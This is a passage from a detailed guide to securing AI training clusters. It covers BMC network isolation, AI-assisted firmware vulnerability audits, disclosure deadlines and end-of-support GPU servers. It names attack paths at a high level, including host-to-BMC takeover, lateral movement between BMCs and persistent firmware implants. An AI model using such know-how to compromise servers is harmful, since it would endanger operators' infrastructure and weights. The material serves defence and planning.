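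The operator first puts the BMCs on their own network, which can be physical or virtual. A physical network has its own cables and switches, whereas a virtual one (VLAN) shares switches with other traffic and relies on their configuration to stay separate. The US Department of Defense's *Network Management Security Guidance At a Glance* illustrates both. NSA and CISA recommend a VLAN, according to SecurityWeek, and iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware* adds that only administrators' machines should be able to reach it. A physical network costs more but is safer for a large cluster, because a mistake on a production switch can't connect the management and production networks.

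Next, the operator removes every route between this network and the internet, the office and the training network. A compromised BMC could also send data to the attacker. Supermicro's *Best Practices BMC Security* advises restricting BMCs' outgoing traffic, including alerts, to a reserved range of addresses. A BMC usually needs to reach only a log server, a time server and a local source of firmware.

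Administrators enter the management network through a gateway, a hardened server used only for this purpose. They log in with a hardware security key, and the gateway records the session and connects them only to the BMCs they need. The lab should have a second gateway in case the first fails, since administrators will need the BMCs most when other systems have failed.

BMCs seldom need to contact each other. Eclypsium warns that if they can, an attacker who controls one could spread across the management network and force thousands of servers to restart repeatedly. Moore recommends a separate VLAN for each device where the network allows it. But one switched network has only 4,094 usable VLAN numbers, so with 4,000 servers port isolation is easier. It lets each BMC reach the gateway but not the others. On some switches this setting applies only between ports on the same switch, so the operator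 must also block traffic between BMCs on different switches.

Each BMC also needs its own long, random password, and Moore advises a different user name for each. IPMI requires the BMC to store passwords in a form it can recover, so an attacker who controls one BMC can read the passwords stored on it. If every machine has different credentials, the stolen ones won't work on the others.

The operator then turns off unused services, starting with IPMI. Disabling IPMI removes the hash leak and also protects against some newer flaws. In September 2026 runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software, including a login bypass, as todb (2026) reported in a blog post also titled *Lights Out*. Administrators can use Redfish instead, but it needs the same isolation, since the MegaRAC login flaw of 2025 was in Redfish. Old monitoring tools may depend on IPMI, so the lab should replace them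 before an emergency.

The BMCs send their logs to a central server, which raises an alert when someone adds an account, changes firmware or attaches a virtual disk. A compromised BMC can send false logs, so the operator should also record traffic at the switches. If a BMC tries to contact another BMC or an internet address, somebody should investigate at once.

### The paths that remain

A host can talk to its own BMC through connections inside the server. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 paper, found that on most servers of the time, an attacker with administrator rights on the host could take over even a fully patched BMC without a password. According to Moore, this works on OpenBMC because it treats commands from the internal channel as if an administrator had sent them. Some BMC chips also have hardware links that let the host read and change the BMC's memory unless the firmware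 turns them off.

runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* describes an attacker using such a connection to cross from a host into the management network and take over the fleet. Port isolation makes the last step much harder. The operator should also disable the internal channel in the BMC's own settings. Moore suggests blocking the host drivers that use it too, but an attacker with administrator rights may be able to load them again. According to Moore, bare-metal providers already disable the channel. With it off, tools on the host can no longer read the BMC's sensors or update its firmware, so the lab has to do both over the management network.

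If a host and its BMC share a network port, any access rule for that port applies to both. Unplugging the BMC's dedicated cable may not isolate it. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* notes that administrators can still reach the BMC through the shared port, and so can an attacker. The operator should set the BMC to use only its dedicated port and check this setting after every firmware update, because some updates erase it.

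Management software is a more valuable target than any single BMC because it holds credentials for all of them. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* notes that attackers can abuse tools that manage many servers at once. The lab can give its monitoring software an account with few rights but needs to check what those rights allow. Moore found that 19 of 22 product entries registered the host's serial console at the lowest privilege level for a logged-in user, although the devices may enforce stricter rules.

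Administrators' computers also connect the two networks, because they are used for email and web browsing as well as for reaching the gateway. An attacker who controls such a computer can wait for its owner to log in to the gateway and then use the open session. Using a separate computer for management work greatly reduces this risk.

| Path | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Host to its own BMC | Turn off the internal channel and network link in the BMC's settings | With administrator rights on a test host, try to list the BMC's accounts |
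| Shared network port | Allow only the dedicated port | Unplug the dedicated cable and look for the BMC on the production network |
| Management software | Separate accounts for monitoring and control; a second person's approval for changes to many servers | Use the monitoring account to try to restart a test server and open its console |
| Administrators' machines | Separate computers for management work; access only through the gateway | Try to reach BMCs directly from the office network and over the VPN |
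| One BMC to another | Port isolation on and between switches | Connect a test machine to a BMC's switch port and try to reach other BMCs |

IBM's *IPMI best practices* recommends scanning for IPMI outside the trusted network. The lab should also scan for Redfish, from every network that should have no access. A scan may find nothing because it is broken, so the operator should first confirm from the gateway that the scan can detect a known BMC.

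On a rented cluster, the provider runs the management network, and the tenant can test only part of it. A bare-metal tenant can check whether its hosts can control their own BMCs, but it should agree on the test with the provider first. For the rest, it has to ask the provider for its latest test results.

### One login flaw under three designs

Suppose a login flaw like the one in MegaRAC affects the 4,000 hosts in the earlier example, where an exploit appears after 12 hours and the operator patches the last host on day 57. Suppose also that an attacker has a job running on 64 of the hosts. The table shows how many BMCs this attacker can reach and how long they stay exposed.

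| Design | Who can still reach the flaw | BMCs the attacker can reach | Exposed host-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network | Anyone in the company, any job on any host, and outsiders if there is a route from the internet | 4,000 | 186,000 |
| Isolated network with port isolation | Administrators, management software, and programs on each host, which can reach that host's BMC | 64 | About 3,000 |
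| The same, with the host interface disabled | Administrators, management software, and anyone with physical access | 0 | 0 |

The second design still lets the attacker take full control of the 64 hosts. The host interface can look like an ordinary network connection, so a job may be able to use it without administrator rights unless the host's firewall blocks it. The lab should therefore repeat the host test in the table from inside an ordinary job.

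The second design also depends heavily on port isolation. If BMCs can connect to each other, the attacker can take over one through its host and use it to attack the rest, which brings the total back to 186,000 host-days. Moving all the BMCs to a separate VLAN therefore gives little protection from this attacker if they can still connect to each other.

The zero in the last row covers only attacks that start from a job. An attacker who steals an administrator's session or takes over the management software can still reach all 4,000 BMCs, and the flaw would then give them administrator rights even if the stolen account had very few rights.

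### Implants that survive in a BMC

If isolation fails before the fix arrives, patching may not remove malware already in the firmware. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malware in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4, the BMC in an older generation of HPE servers. According to Moore's timeline, it had been in place since about 2020 and could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed faked the installation and remained in place.

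Few other implants are publicly known, though most organisations cannot detect one. Lava saw a ransom note on the login page of one exposed iLO 4, but nobody has confirmed that the attacker encrypted anything. According to SecurityWeek's account of the NSA and CISA sheet, several common defences can miss a compromised BMC, including host security software and network intrusion detection.

The two agencies recommend monitoring the integrity of BMC firmware and moving sensitive workloads to better-protected machines. If only some of a lab's servers have BMCs that support attestation, the lab could use those servers for the jobs that hold its most valuable weights. It should also encrypt the disks on every host, so that an attacker who boots a server from a virtual disk can't simply read the checkpoints stored on that server.

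### How long isolation can stand in for a patch

Unlike a patch, isolation can be in place before anyone finds a flaw, and the operator doesn't have to wait for a server maker to provide it. It also protects against zero-days, and against the IPMI hash leak where a tool still needs that protocol. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* recommends isolation for devices without a patch, and many devices may lack one. Moore announced 123 findings in August 2026, most of them in BMCs, and Kerner described the vulnerabilities as largely unpatched.

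Isolating the management network protects well against people who scan the internet, malware on an office computer and, if the host interface is off, a malicious job. It protects much less against a dishonest administrator, an attacker who controls the gateway, or someone with access to the data centre.

The isolation also weakens over time as exceptions accumulate. A supplier needs remote access for a repair, a monitoring tool needs a new firewall rule, or a replacement board arrives with its shared port switched on. Suppose a lab adds five exceptions a month and each has a 2% chance of opening an unintended route to the BMCs. The chance that at least one route is open is 18% after two months and 70% after a year. If the lab tests every month and closes any route it finds, the chance never rises above about 10%. These rates are invented, but a lab can estimate its own by recording how many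 exceptions it adds and how many fail the tests.

Without monthly tests, there is therefore an 18% chance that the isolation has failed by the end of the 60 days that CISA's directive can allow for such a flaw. Each firewall exception should have an owner and an expiry date, and the firewall should remove it automatically unless somebody renews it.

A lab that relies on isolation for years also builds up many unpatched flaws, which anyone who gets past the network's gateway can exploit. In Moore's internal sample, known flaws left 8% of devices open to an attacker without a password, and his new findings raised this to 29%.

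A lab can reasonably rely on isolation during the weeks between a flaw's disclosure and the server maker's fix, if the host interface is off and the lab has recently run the tests. It can then install the fix at the next planned restart instead of stopping a training run. If a test fails, the lab should treat every BMC the test reached as exposed since the last successful test. It should close the route, look for intruders and patch those machines first.

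## Auditing closed vendor firmware with AI models

Isolation protects a BMC even from flaws that nobody has found yet. An AI lab can also search for those flaws itself, because a model that can turn a patch into an exploit can examine firmware that has no patch. A lab that finds a flaw before attackers do can warn the vendor and protect its own servers.

One recent discovery suggests that serious flaws remain even in code that many people have checked. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* that an unreleased model had found a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most servers' system firmware. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that the faulty code dates from April 2008. An attacker who can send a malicious message to a server while it starts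 up over a network can run code on it without a login, before Secure Boot can intervene. Auditors and automated tests had missed the flaw, but Google's AI also found it independently.

The model could read EDK II's source code, but much of the firmware in a training server is available only in compiled form, which makes every stage of an audit harder.

### From a firmware image to a confirmed flaw

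The lab first needs the firmware image. Server makers usually offer BMC and system firmware for download, sometimes only to customers with a support contract. If there is no download, a technician can often read the image from the chip on a spare board. The licence may forbid reverse engineering. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the company's own research on closed software to products it has permission to test. A lab can ask for permission to test in its purchase contract, and some vendors also grant it through bug bounty programmes.

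The next step is to unpack the image. A BMC image usually contains a small Linux system, so unpacking it produces ordinary programs and settings files. Eclypsium found that AMI's images were not encrypted. Firmware for GPUs and security chips is sometimes encrypted, and the key may exist only inside the device and at the vendor. Auditors may then be unable to examine that component further without the vendor's help.

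The lab then has to recover readable code from the compiled programs. Microsoft publishes function names for Windows, which helped the model in Anthropic's patch tests, but firmware vendors usually remove them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code for closed programs without these names. The researchers then gave it both the reconstruction and the original program, and told it to look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the original. The check is necessary because a reconstruction can contain errors that look like flaws. Analysis tools also have weaker support for the unusual processors in some network cards.

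Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, starting with the highest rated, and a final copy discarded reports that were wrong or trivial. In a BMC, the login code and the firmware signature check would be worth examining first.

Confirming a flaw is harder in closed firmware than in most software. When researchers have the source code, they can build a version that reports memory errors. For closed firmware, they need an emulator or the device. The open-source emulator QEMU can imitate some common BMC chips, but not all of a server's sensors and power circuits. GPUs and fast network cards generally have no comparable public emulator, so the lab has to test on real hardware, and a failed attempt can leave a board unable to start. An AI lab owns more of this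 hardware than most researchers do, but a server can't train models while it is being used for testing, so servers with broken GPUs but working BMCs make good test machines.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws in closed operating systems and browsers, as well as firmware flaws that let the team take full control of smartphones. Vendors had not fixed any of these flaws in April 2026, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes of two reports, which others can later use to confirm that the reports existed in April, but not that the findings were correct. The security vendor Penligent argues that the public evidence is much stronger for source code than for compiled programs alone.

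A test by the security company Forescout provides better evidence on embedded software. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Forescout used generally available Claude models to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, some open source and some compiled. These stacks are the software that lets devices communicate over networks. The system produced 312 separate candidate flaws. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, 66 of which were previously unknown. The models cost at most $2,300. The search took about ten hours, and validation took about 80, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate. Preparing the system took additional work.

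Inspecting compiled code cost about six times as much as inspecting source code and took twice as long. The model charges would still be small for a lab. The experts' time would matter more, since a BMC flaw could easily take much longer than 15 minutes to confirm.

Forescout's system rediscovered only 33 (40%) of the 82 known flaws that the researchers used for comparison. If it did equally well on the flaws attackers will find next, an audit would warn the lab in advance about two in five of them. Stronger models may do better, but a lab shouldn't treat a component as safe just because an audit found nothing.

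The system was also better at finding memory errors than mistakes in logic or design. This is a serious limitation for auditing BMCs, where several of the worst flaws are logic errors in the login. Kerner describes one in Supermicro's firmware, where a fixed password meant to stop password hashes from leaking became a way to bypass the login. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found complete login bypasses in web applications, but acknowledge that these are harder to verify than memory errors.

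None of these tests covered closed firmware from a BMC, a GPU or a data-centre network card. The published results for training clusters concern open-source layers. Anthropic's public list of findings includes a flaw in runc, which starts containers, that could let a malicious image write to the host's files. It also includes a memory error in Firecracker, AWS's software for running small virtual machines, and two Linux kernel flaws that could give an ordinary user full control.

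### Project Glasswing and the patching bottleneck

Vendors can audit their own firmware using its source code, which avoids most of these obstacles. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview for this kind of work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, AWS, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners. Together, these companies make much of the hardware and software in training clusters. Anthropic expected the work to include testing compiled programs without their source. NVIDIA's membership makes it more plausible that AI helped find the 114 flaws in its September bulletin, but doesn't prove it.

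In a first update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare accounted for 400 of them. The partners counted their own findings, and Anthropic gave no separate figures for NVIDIA or Broadcom, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws were in firmware or GPU drivers.

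The figures for Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects received more outside scrutiny. Security firms that Anthropic engaged, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. A lab that acts on a model's severity ratings without review would treat many lesser problems as emergencies.

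Anthropic concluded that people's capacity to verify, report and fix flaws had become the bottleneck. By the May update, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, or 14%. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 629 patches for 5,087 reports of all severities, or 12%. The two groups of flaws differ, many reports were recent, and Anthropic may miss patches that developers don't announce, but developers were clearly receiving reports much faster than they were fixing flaws.

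An outside check, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were still unpublished after Anthropic's own 90-day limit. In November Anthropic confirmed that serious flaws had passed the limit and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to these models, including some in the hardware industry. 9to5Mac cites a report that Samsung, which makes memory chips and solid-state drives, is one of them. Since 6 October, other security teams have been able to apply for similar access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, so a company without a strong model of its own could still run an audit.

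Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

### Starting with the vendor's own updates

A small team could take months to audit every component in full. It is better to start by comparing each new firmware image with the previous one, because there is far less changed code to review.

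An AI model can compare a firmware update with the previous version to find security fixes that the vendor didn't announce. A lab that did this with NVIDIA's "security hardening" release for ConnectX cards, for example, might have learned on the first day that the update was urgent. The model can also check whether a fix is complete, as Eclypsium did for AMI's firmware and Binarly did for Supermicro's.

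Attackers can run the same comparison within hours, so the lab should start it automatically whenever a vendor publishes an image.

### What a lab can do with an unfixed flaw

Even if a model finds a flaw and writes a correct patch, the lab usually can't build and sign a firmware image that the server will accept. It still has to wait for the firmware supplier and the server maker to release a fix.

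The lab should report the flaw to both companies at once, with a test that reproduces it. If many server makers use the same firmware, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help reach the others. The lab needs to protect the report and any exploit carefully, since a thief could use them against every affected server. Quartz (2026) reports that Glasswing partners, who originally had to keep their findings inside the programme, may now share them with regulators, industry groups and others if they follow responsible disclosure. A lab in the programme could therefore warn another operator before the flaw becomes public.

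Until the fix arrives, the lab can disable, isolate or replace the affected part.

| Where the flaw is | Disable | Isolate | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC login or Redfish | The affected service, if administrators have another way in | Allow connections only from the management gateway | Move the most valuable weights to servers with different BMC firmware |
| Network startup code | Network startup, on servers that can start from a local disk | Keep jobs and other untrusted machines off the network used for startup | Use a server model that already has the fix |
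| Network card | Virtual functions, if no job needs them | Run only trusted virtual machines on those hosts | Fit a card with different firmware |
| GPU firmware | The affected feature, if the vendor provides a setting | Accept only reviewed jobs on those hosts | Rarely practical for a whole cluster |

The second row applies to the EDK II flaw. Anthropic warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises operators to track the fix separately for each server model. A host is exposed only while it starts over the network, but a cluster update may restart thousands of hosts on the same day. The lab should close the startup network to untrusted machines before the next large update.

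### The new disclosure deadlines

Researchers who report a flaw privately usually set a date on which they will publish it, so that the vendor can't postpone a fix indefinitely. Project Zero long gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that limit, gave users another 30 to install the fix. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero can still make exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, but expects them to be rare.

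Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the disclosure deadline is 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details, down from 45. For software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure, it will agree on a timetable with the vendor. Anthropic doesn't specify whether server firmware qualifies.

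Both policies depend partly on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw during the private period. Anthropic says such rediscovery is happening more often but gives no rate. Google's independent discovery of the EDK II flaw is one example.

### What 30 days means for server firmware

A 30-day limit would have expired long before most of the firmware fixes described earlier were ready. AMI presumably had the report of the MegaRAC login flaw by the day it reserved the CVE number. HPE's corrected firmware, the earliest known, was dated 62 days later, and AMI published its fix 103 days after the reservation. Validation alone took at least seven weeks for Meta's network cards from outside vendors.

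We can use the 4,000-host example to estimate the effect. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on day 0, and the firmware supplier and server maker need 75 days to produce an update, which they keep secret until it is ready. The lab then tests the update for seven days and rolls it out over 20. An exploit appears 12 hours after either the update or the technical details become public. The last column shows the case where an attacker already has a working exploit on day 0.

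| Deadline and arrival of the fix | Host-days if no attacker has the flaw before publication | Host-days if an attacker has an exploit on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, fix on day 75 | 66,000 | 368,000 |
| 30 days, fix still on day 75 | 246,000 | 368,000 |
| 30 days, fix on day 45 | 126,000 | 248,000 |
| 30 days, fix on day 30 | 66,000 | 188,000 |

If the shorter deadline doesn't speed up the fix, it only adds exposure. If the fix arrives by day 30, the shorter deadline adds no exposure and greatly reduces the risk from an attacker who already knows about the flaw. If the fix arrives on day 45, expected exposure falls only if the chance of such an attacker is above one in three. These totals assume that a secret attacker and a published exploit are equally dangerous per day. A lab that fears a well-funded spy more than mass attacks would accept the shorter deadline even if that chance were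 somewhat lower.

With open-source firmware such as EDK II, however, attackers can work out the flaw from the code change once developers publish it, so postponing the technical details gives server makers little extra protection.

### The case for and against shorter limits

Deadlines seem to put pressure on vendors. Project Zero (2019) examined 1,927 reports from the period when it allowed a 14-day extension. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these flaws within 90 days and another 238, about one in eight, within the extension, which Project Zero has now abolished. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Silvanovich also said that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31.

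That record is encouraging for open-source software but is weak evidence about servers. A volunteer project can finish by publishing corrected code, but a server maker still has most of its work to do after that. Similarly, Tim Willis of Project Zero noted in 2025 that a patch passed from one vendor to another doesn't protect users until they install it (iTnews, *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*).

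Vendors told Project Zero that a strict deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported before more serious ones, and that companies with no chance of meeting it might stop trying. In the ITPro article, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that overworked maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys replies that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

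The argument for 30 days is convincing for software whose developers can ship an update directly to users, but 30 days seems too short at present for firmware that passes through a server maker. HD Moore, who presented research on BMCs in August 2026, planned instead to withhold the details until the manufacturers had dealt with the flaws, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Without a deadline, though, a slow maker can leave its customers exposed and uninformed for years.

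A reasonable compromise would be to publish the affected products and available workarounds on day 30, and withhold the technical details until server makers have had more time. Naming the product and the faulty feature could still help an attacker's model find the flaw.

Project Zero already gives a limited early warning. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publishes the vendor, product and disclosure deadline about a week after reporting a vulnerability, without technical details. Google's AI project Big Sleep joined the trial. A lab can watch these notices for its own suppliers and immediately ask the server maker whether its server models are affected. If the maker can't promise an update before the deadline, the lab should test and deploy its compensating controls by then.

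## Running hardware after its security support ends

Compensating controls give a lab time until a fix arrives, but an old server may never get one. Vendors stop issuing security fixes for a product at its end of support. A flaw found after that date stays open until the operator retires the machine, so the exposure calculation uses the retirement date instead of the date of the last fix.

### Which support date counts

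A GPU server depends on at least seven components, each with its own end-of-support date: the GPU driver branch, the GPU firmware, the BMC, the system firmware, the network card, the switch software and the host's operating system. An attacker may need a flaw in only one of them, so the server may be exposed once the earliest of these dates passes.

The operator can postpone some of these dates by upgrading. For example, support for the R535 driver branch ended in June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. Its last release was in April, so R535 has no fix for the 98 driver flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in September. An A100 or H100 server can move to a newer branch and keep receiving security fixes. But if the server maker stops building BMC images for that model, the operator has no newer BMC firmware to install.

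For each layer, an inventory should record when support ends for the installed version and when it ends for the last version the hardware can run. The first date is the deadline for upgrading, and after the second, no upgrade can restore support for that layer on that machine.

NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* gives production driver branches one year of support and long-term branches three, with critical security updates "on a reasonable effort basis". New feature branches get no updates after their release, according to NVIDIA's *Developer Tools & Techniques*. The community site endoflife.date can mislead because it lists a year of security support for feature branches too. It dates the end of R610 to August 2027, a year later than NVIDIA does.

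### Support dates from the V100 to the B300

| GPU | Announced | Driver branches | End of driver support | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | R580 is the last | June 2028 | End of GPU firmware fixes |
| A100 | 2020 | R580, R595 | No date for the GPU itself | Last driver branch; end of GPU firmware fixes |
| H100 | 2022 | R580, R595 | No date for the GPU itself | The same |
| B200 | 2024 | R580, R595 | No date for the GPU itself | The same |
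| B300 | 2025 | R580, R595 | No date for the GPU itself | The same |

Support for NVIDIA's R595 driver ends in March 2027, and support for R580 ends in June 2028. NVIDIA's paid software suite, AI Enterprise, includes R580 until July 2028, and endoflife.date lists its end of support as 4 August, so June is the safest date to plan for.

NVIDIA's *Hardware & Software Support and Lifecycle* promises customers with an active subscription software support for GPUs that virtual machines share, for at least six years after the last GPU of a model ships. NVIDIA (2026) lists July 2028 as the end of support for the V100, but its list doesn't include the A100, H100 or B200.

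Operators can only estimate when support for the A100 will end. The small server maker One Stop Systems took its last orders for 80 GB models in April 2024 and planned to ship the last ones that December, according to its notice *NVIDIA HGX A100 4-GPU 80GB, NVIDIA PCIe A100 80GB CoWoS HBM2*. In the forum thread *A100 80G End of Life*, someone who appears to work for NVIDIA wrote that software support typically lasts at least three years after the last orders, and usually much longer. On that basis, support could end as early as April 2027. If it lasts six years from the last shipment, it would end in late 2030. An operator who needs a firmer date can ask for one in writing.

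NVIDIA has also withdrawn support after announcing it. In November 2025 it released version 8.0 of the infrastructure software in AI Enterprise with support for the V100. In May 2026 it removed the V100 from version 8.1 and, retroactively, from 8.0, according to its *End of Life Notices*. The change affected software for sharing GPUs between virtual machines. Customers could stay on the older 7.x line, but a lab that had just upgraded its V100 servers to 8.0 would have had to move them again.

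NVIDIA's security-update dates for gaming cards don't apply to its data-centre GPUs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases important GeForce Security Update Driver for GeForce GTX 10 Series* quotes NVIDIA as saying that GeForce cards from the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations will get quarterly security updates through October 2028. The V100 is also a Volta GPU, but its fixes end four months earlier, according to NVIDIA's data-centre list.

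### Server makers may stop first

NVIDIA has supported the V100 for so long that the GPU driver may not be the first component to lose support. In the forum thread *Where I can find the product support lifecycle of V100 & A100?*, NVIDIA referred a customer with ordinary GPU cards to the server maker for lifecycle dates. The customer later reported that HPE said it would support the hardware for at least five years, and perhaps offer limited support after that.

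Cisco also gave NVIDIA's P100 cards five years of support, counted from the day it stopped selling them. *Cisco Select NVIDIA GPU*, a reseller's summary of Cisco's notices, gives the end date as 30 April 2024. NVIDIA still listed the P100 in an R580 driver release of June 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). An owner could therefore have a current driver for a card that Cisco no longer supports.

Cisco stopped selling a server with eight H100 GPUs on 19 July 2025 (Cisco, 2025). If it again provides five years of support after the end of sale, support will end around July 2030, and only customers with an active, paid contract will get it. A lab that bought the server two years before sales ended would have seven years of support, while one that bought it on the last day would have five. Before buying an older model at a discount, a lab should ask when sales will end.

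How long an operator can get BMC fixes also depends on how long the server maker keeps merging them from its BMC supplier. When Binarly reported an old Lighttpd bug in BMC firmware in 2024, Intel and Lenovo declined to fix products that had passed their end of support. The purchase contract should specify how long the maker will deliver BMC security fixes, including those that depend on a supplier.

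### How long operators keep AI servers

Company accounts give a rough idea of how long large operators expect to use their servers. In annual reports filed in early 2025, Meta raised the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, while Amazon cut that of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Alphabet and the GPU cloud company CoreWeave used six years. These are the periods over which the companies spread the purchase cost, and a server that still works may stay in use longer.

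Hardware kept in service for six years runs for a year after a five-year support contract ends. No single driver branch lasts six years either, so the operator has to plan at least one move to a new branch, and usually two.

Operators often use old GPUs for inference (running finished models for users) or internal research. Adding them to a synchronous training job would slow the newer GPUs to their speed. Inference requests are mostly independent, so a slower server can take fewer of them.

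A server that no longer gets security updates may still hold valuable weights, because a model has to be in GPU memory to answer requests. An old server with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough to hold a 405-billion-parameter model, which takes up 405 GB at one byte per parameter. Research machines may also have forgotten checkpoints on their disks and accounts for many users. A lab that ranks its servers by the price of their GPUs will probably place these too low.

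### When support lapses through a contract

The operator from NVIDIA's forum, whom Dell had referred to NVIDIA about the May driver flaws, had mostly recent GPUs but no NVIDIA support licence. *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the drivers on the operator's 11 servers. Comparing them with the corrected versions for each branch shows that only three servers had the fix.

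| Servers | Driver | State for the May flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Three with A100, L40S or H100 GPUs | 580.173.02 | Fixed |
| Three with L4 GPUs | 580.65.06 | Needs a newer R580 release |
| Three with A100 GPUs | 535.261.03 | Needs R535's final release, or a newer branch |
| One with L40S GPUs | 535.129.03 | The same |
| One with H100 GPUs | 575.57.08 | No fix on this branch |

Of the eight unfixed machines, the H100 server had the most powerful GPUs but the worst driver, R575. R575 was a feature branch, and its only Linux data-centre release came out in June 2025. So when the operator posted, the server was on a branch that gets no security updates, although NVIDIA fully supported its GPUs.

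The operator didn't need a licence for the corrected drivers, since NVIDIA offers ordinary data-centre drivers as free downloads, but no one was obliged to answer its questions. Under NVIDIA's (2026) support policy, a company that builds NVIDIA's enterprise software into its own product must support its own customers. The company can take a problem to NVIDIA, but its customers cannot. A buyer should find out before signing which company will answer questions about a driver flaw.

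A customer who lets NVIDIA support lapse for two years and then buys one more year must pay for all three years, plus any reinstatement fee. NVIDIA doesn't have to renew support it no longer offers.

Even a current support contract may not speed up a security fix, because NVIDIA ranks support requests by how badly a fault disrupts the customer's work. A dangerous flaw in a server that still runs normally would probably rank as moderate at most, and NVIDIA aims to resolve moderate issues in under 120 days on its most expensive plan. Support is worth buying for answers and early notice of fixes, but the lab still needs its own process for tracking security bulletins.

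### CISA's directive on unsupported edge devices

In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways, that are reachable from the internet or another external network. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet with the FBI and the UK's NCSC, treats a device as unsupported once its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or patches it. State attackers use such devices to enter newer, supported systems.

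Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* lists the deadlines:

- **3 months:** finish an inventory of unsupported edge devices.
- **12 months:** remove devices that had already passed their end of support.
- **18 months:** replace all the other unsupported devices in the inventory.
- **24 months:** have a process that continuously looks for more.

If the hardware still has support but its software doesn't, agencies must update the software immediately. A lab could apply the same rule to an H100 server on R575.

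The directive wouldn't cover most of a training cluster, even at a federal agency, because GPU servers and BMCs normally sit deep inside the network. It may cover a gateway or switch at the cluster's edge. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape With Sweeping Mandate*, the directive also applies to agencies' contracts for managed network hardware and hosted services. A lab that rents its cluster could similarly require the provider to disclose the hardware's support dates.

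Private labs can insist on a removal date, as CISA does. Otherwise, an isolated server with no fix coming can stay in use for years because removing it never seems urgent.

### What to do with an unsupported server

Before support ends, the operator should install the last update for every layer and save copies of the firmware images and instructions, in case the maker takes them down. After that it has four choices, which it should consider in this order.

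1. **Buy extended support.** The contract must include new security firmware. Many maintenance contracts cover only repairs and spare parts, and an independent repair company can't sign a BMC image for the server maker.
2. **Move the server to less sensitive work.** It can run public models or tests with no private data. The lab first erases the old checkpoints and removes any passwords or keys that give access to other systems.
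3. **Isolate it.** The lab blocks connections from the old server to newer ones and accepts only reviewed jobs. Isolating the management network protects the BMC, but it does nothing about a flaw in the GPU driver or the network card.
4. **Retire and wipe it.** GPU memory loses its contents without power, but disks don't. If the lab encrypted them, it can destroy the keys and then check that nobody can read the data. For the most valuable weights, destroying the disks as well costs little. The BMC, DPU and switches hold passwords and settings of their own, which the lab should erase and also cancel everywhere else.

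Less sensitive work and isolation go well together, since neither is enough for a server that many people use.

### A cluster bought in 2022 and planned to run until 2028

Suppose a lab received 500 A100 servers on 1 July 2022 and plans to retire them on 31 December 2028. The table's dates for the server maker, network cards and switches are invented.

| Layer | End of support | What could extend it |
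|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, the host's operating system | First half of 2027 | A paid extension or a newer release |
| BMC, system firmware and GPU baseboard | 30 June 2027, after five years | Only an extension from the server maker |
| Network card firmware | October 2027 | A newer branch |
| Switch software | December 2027 | A newer version, if the switch can run it |
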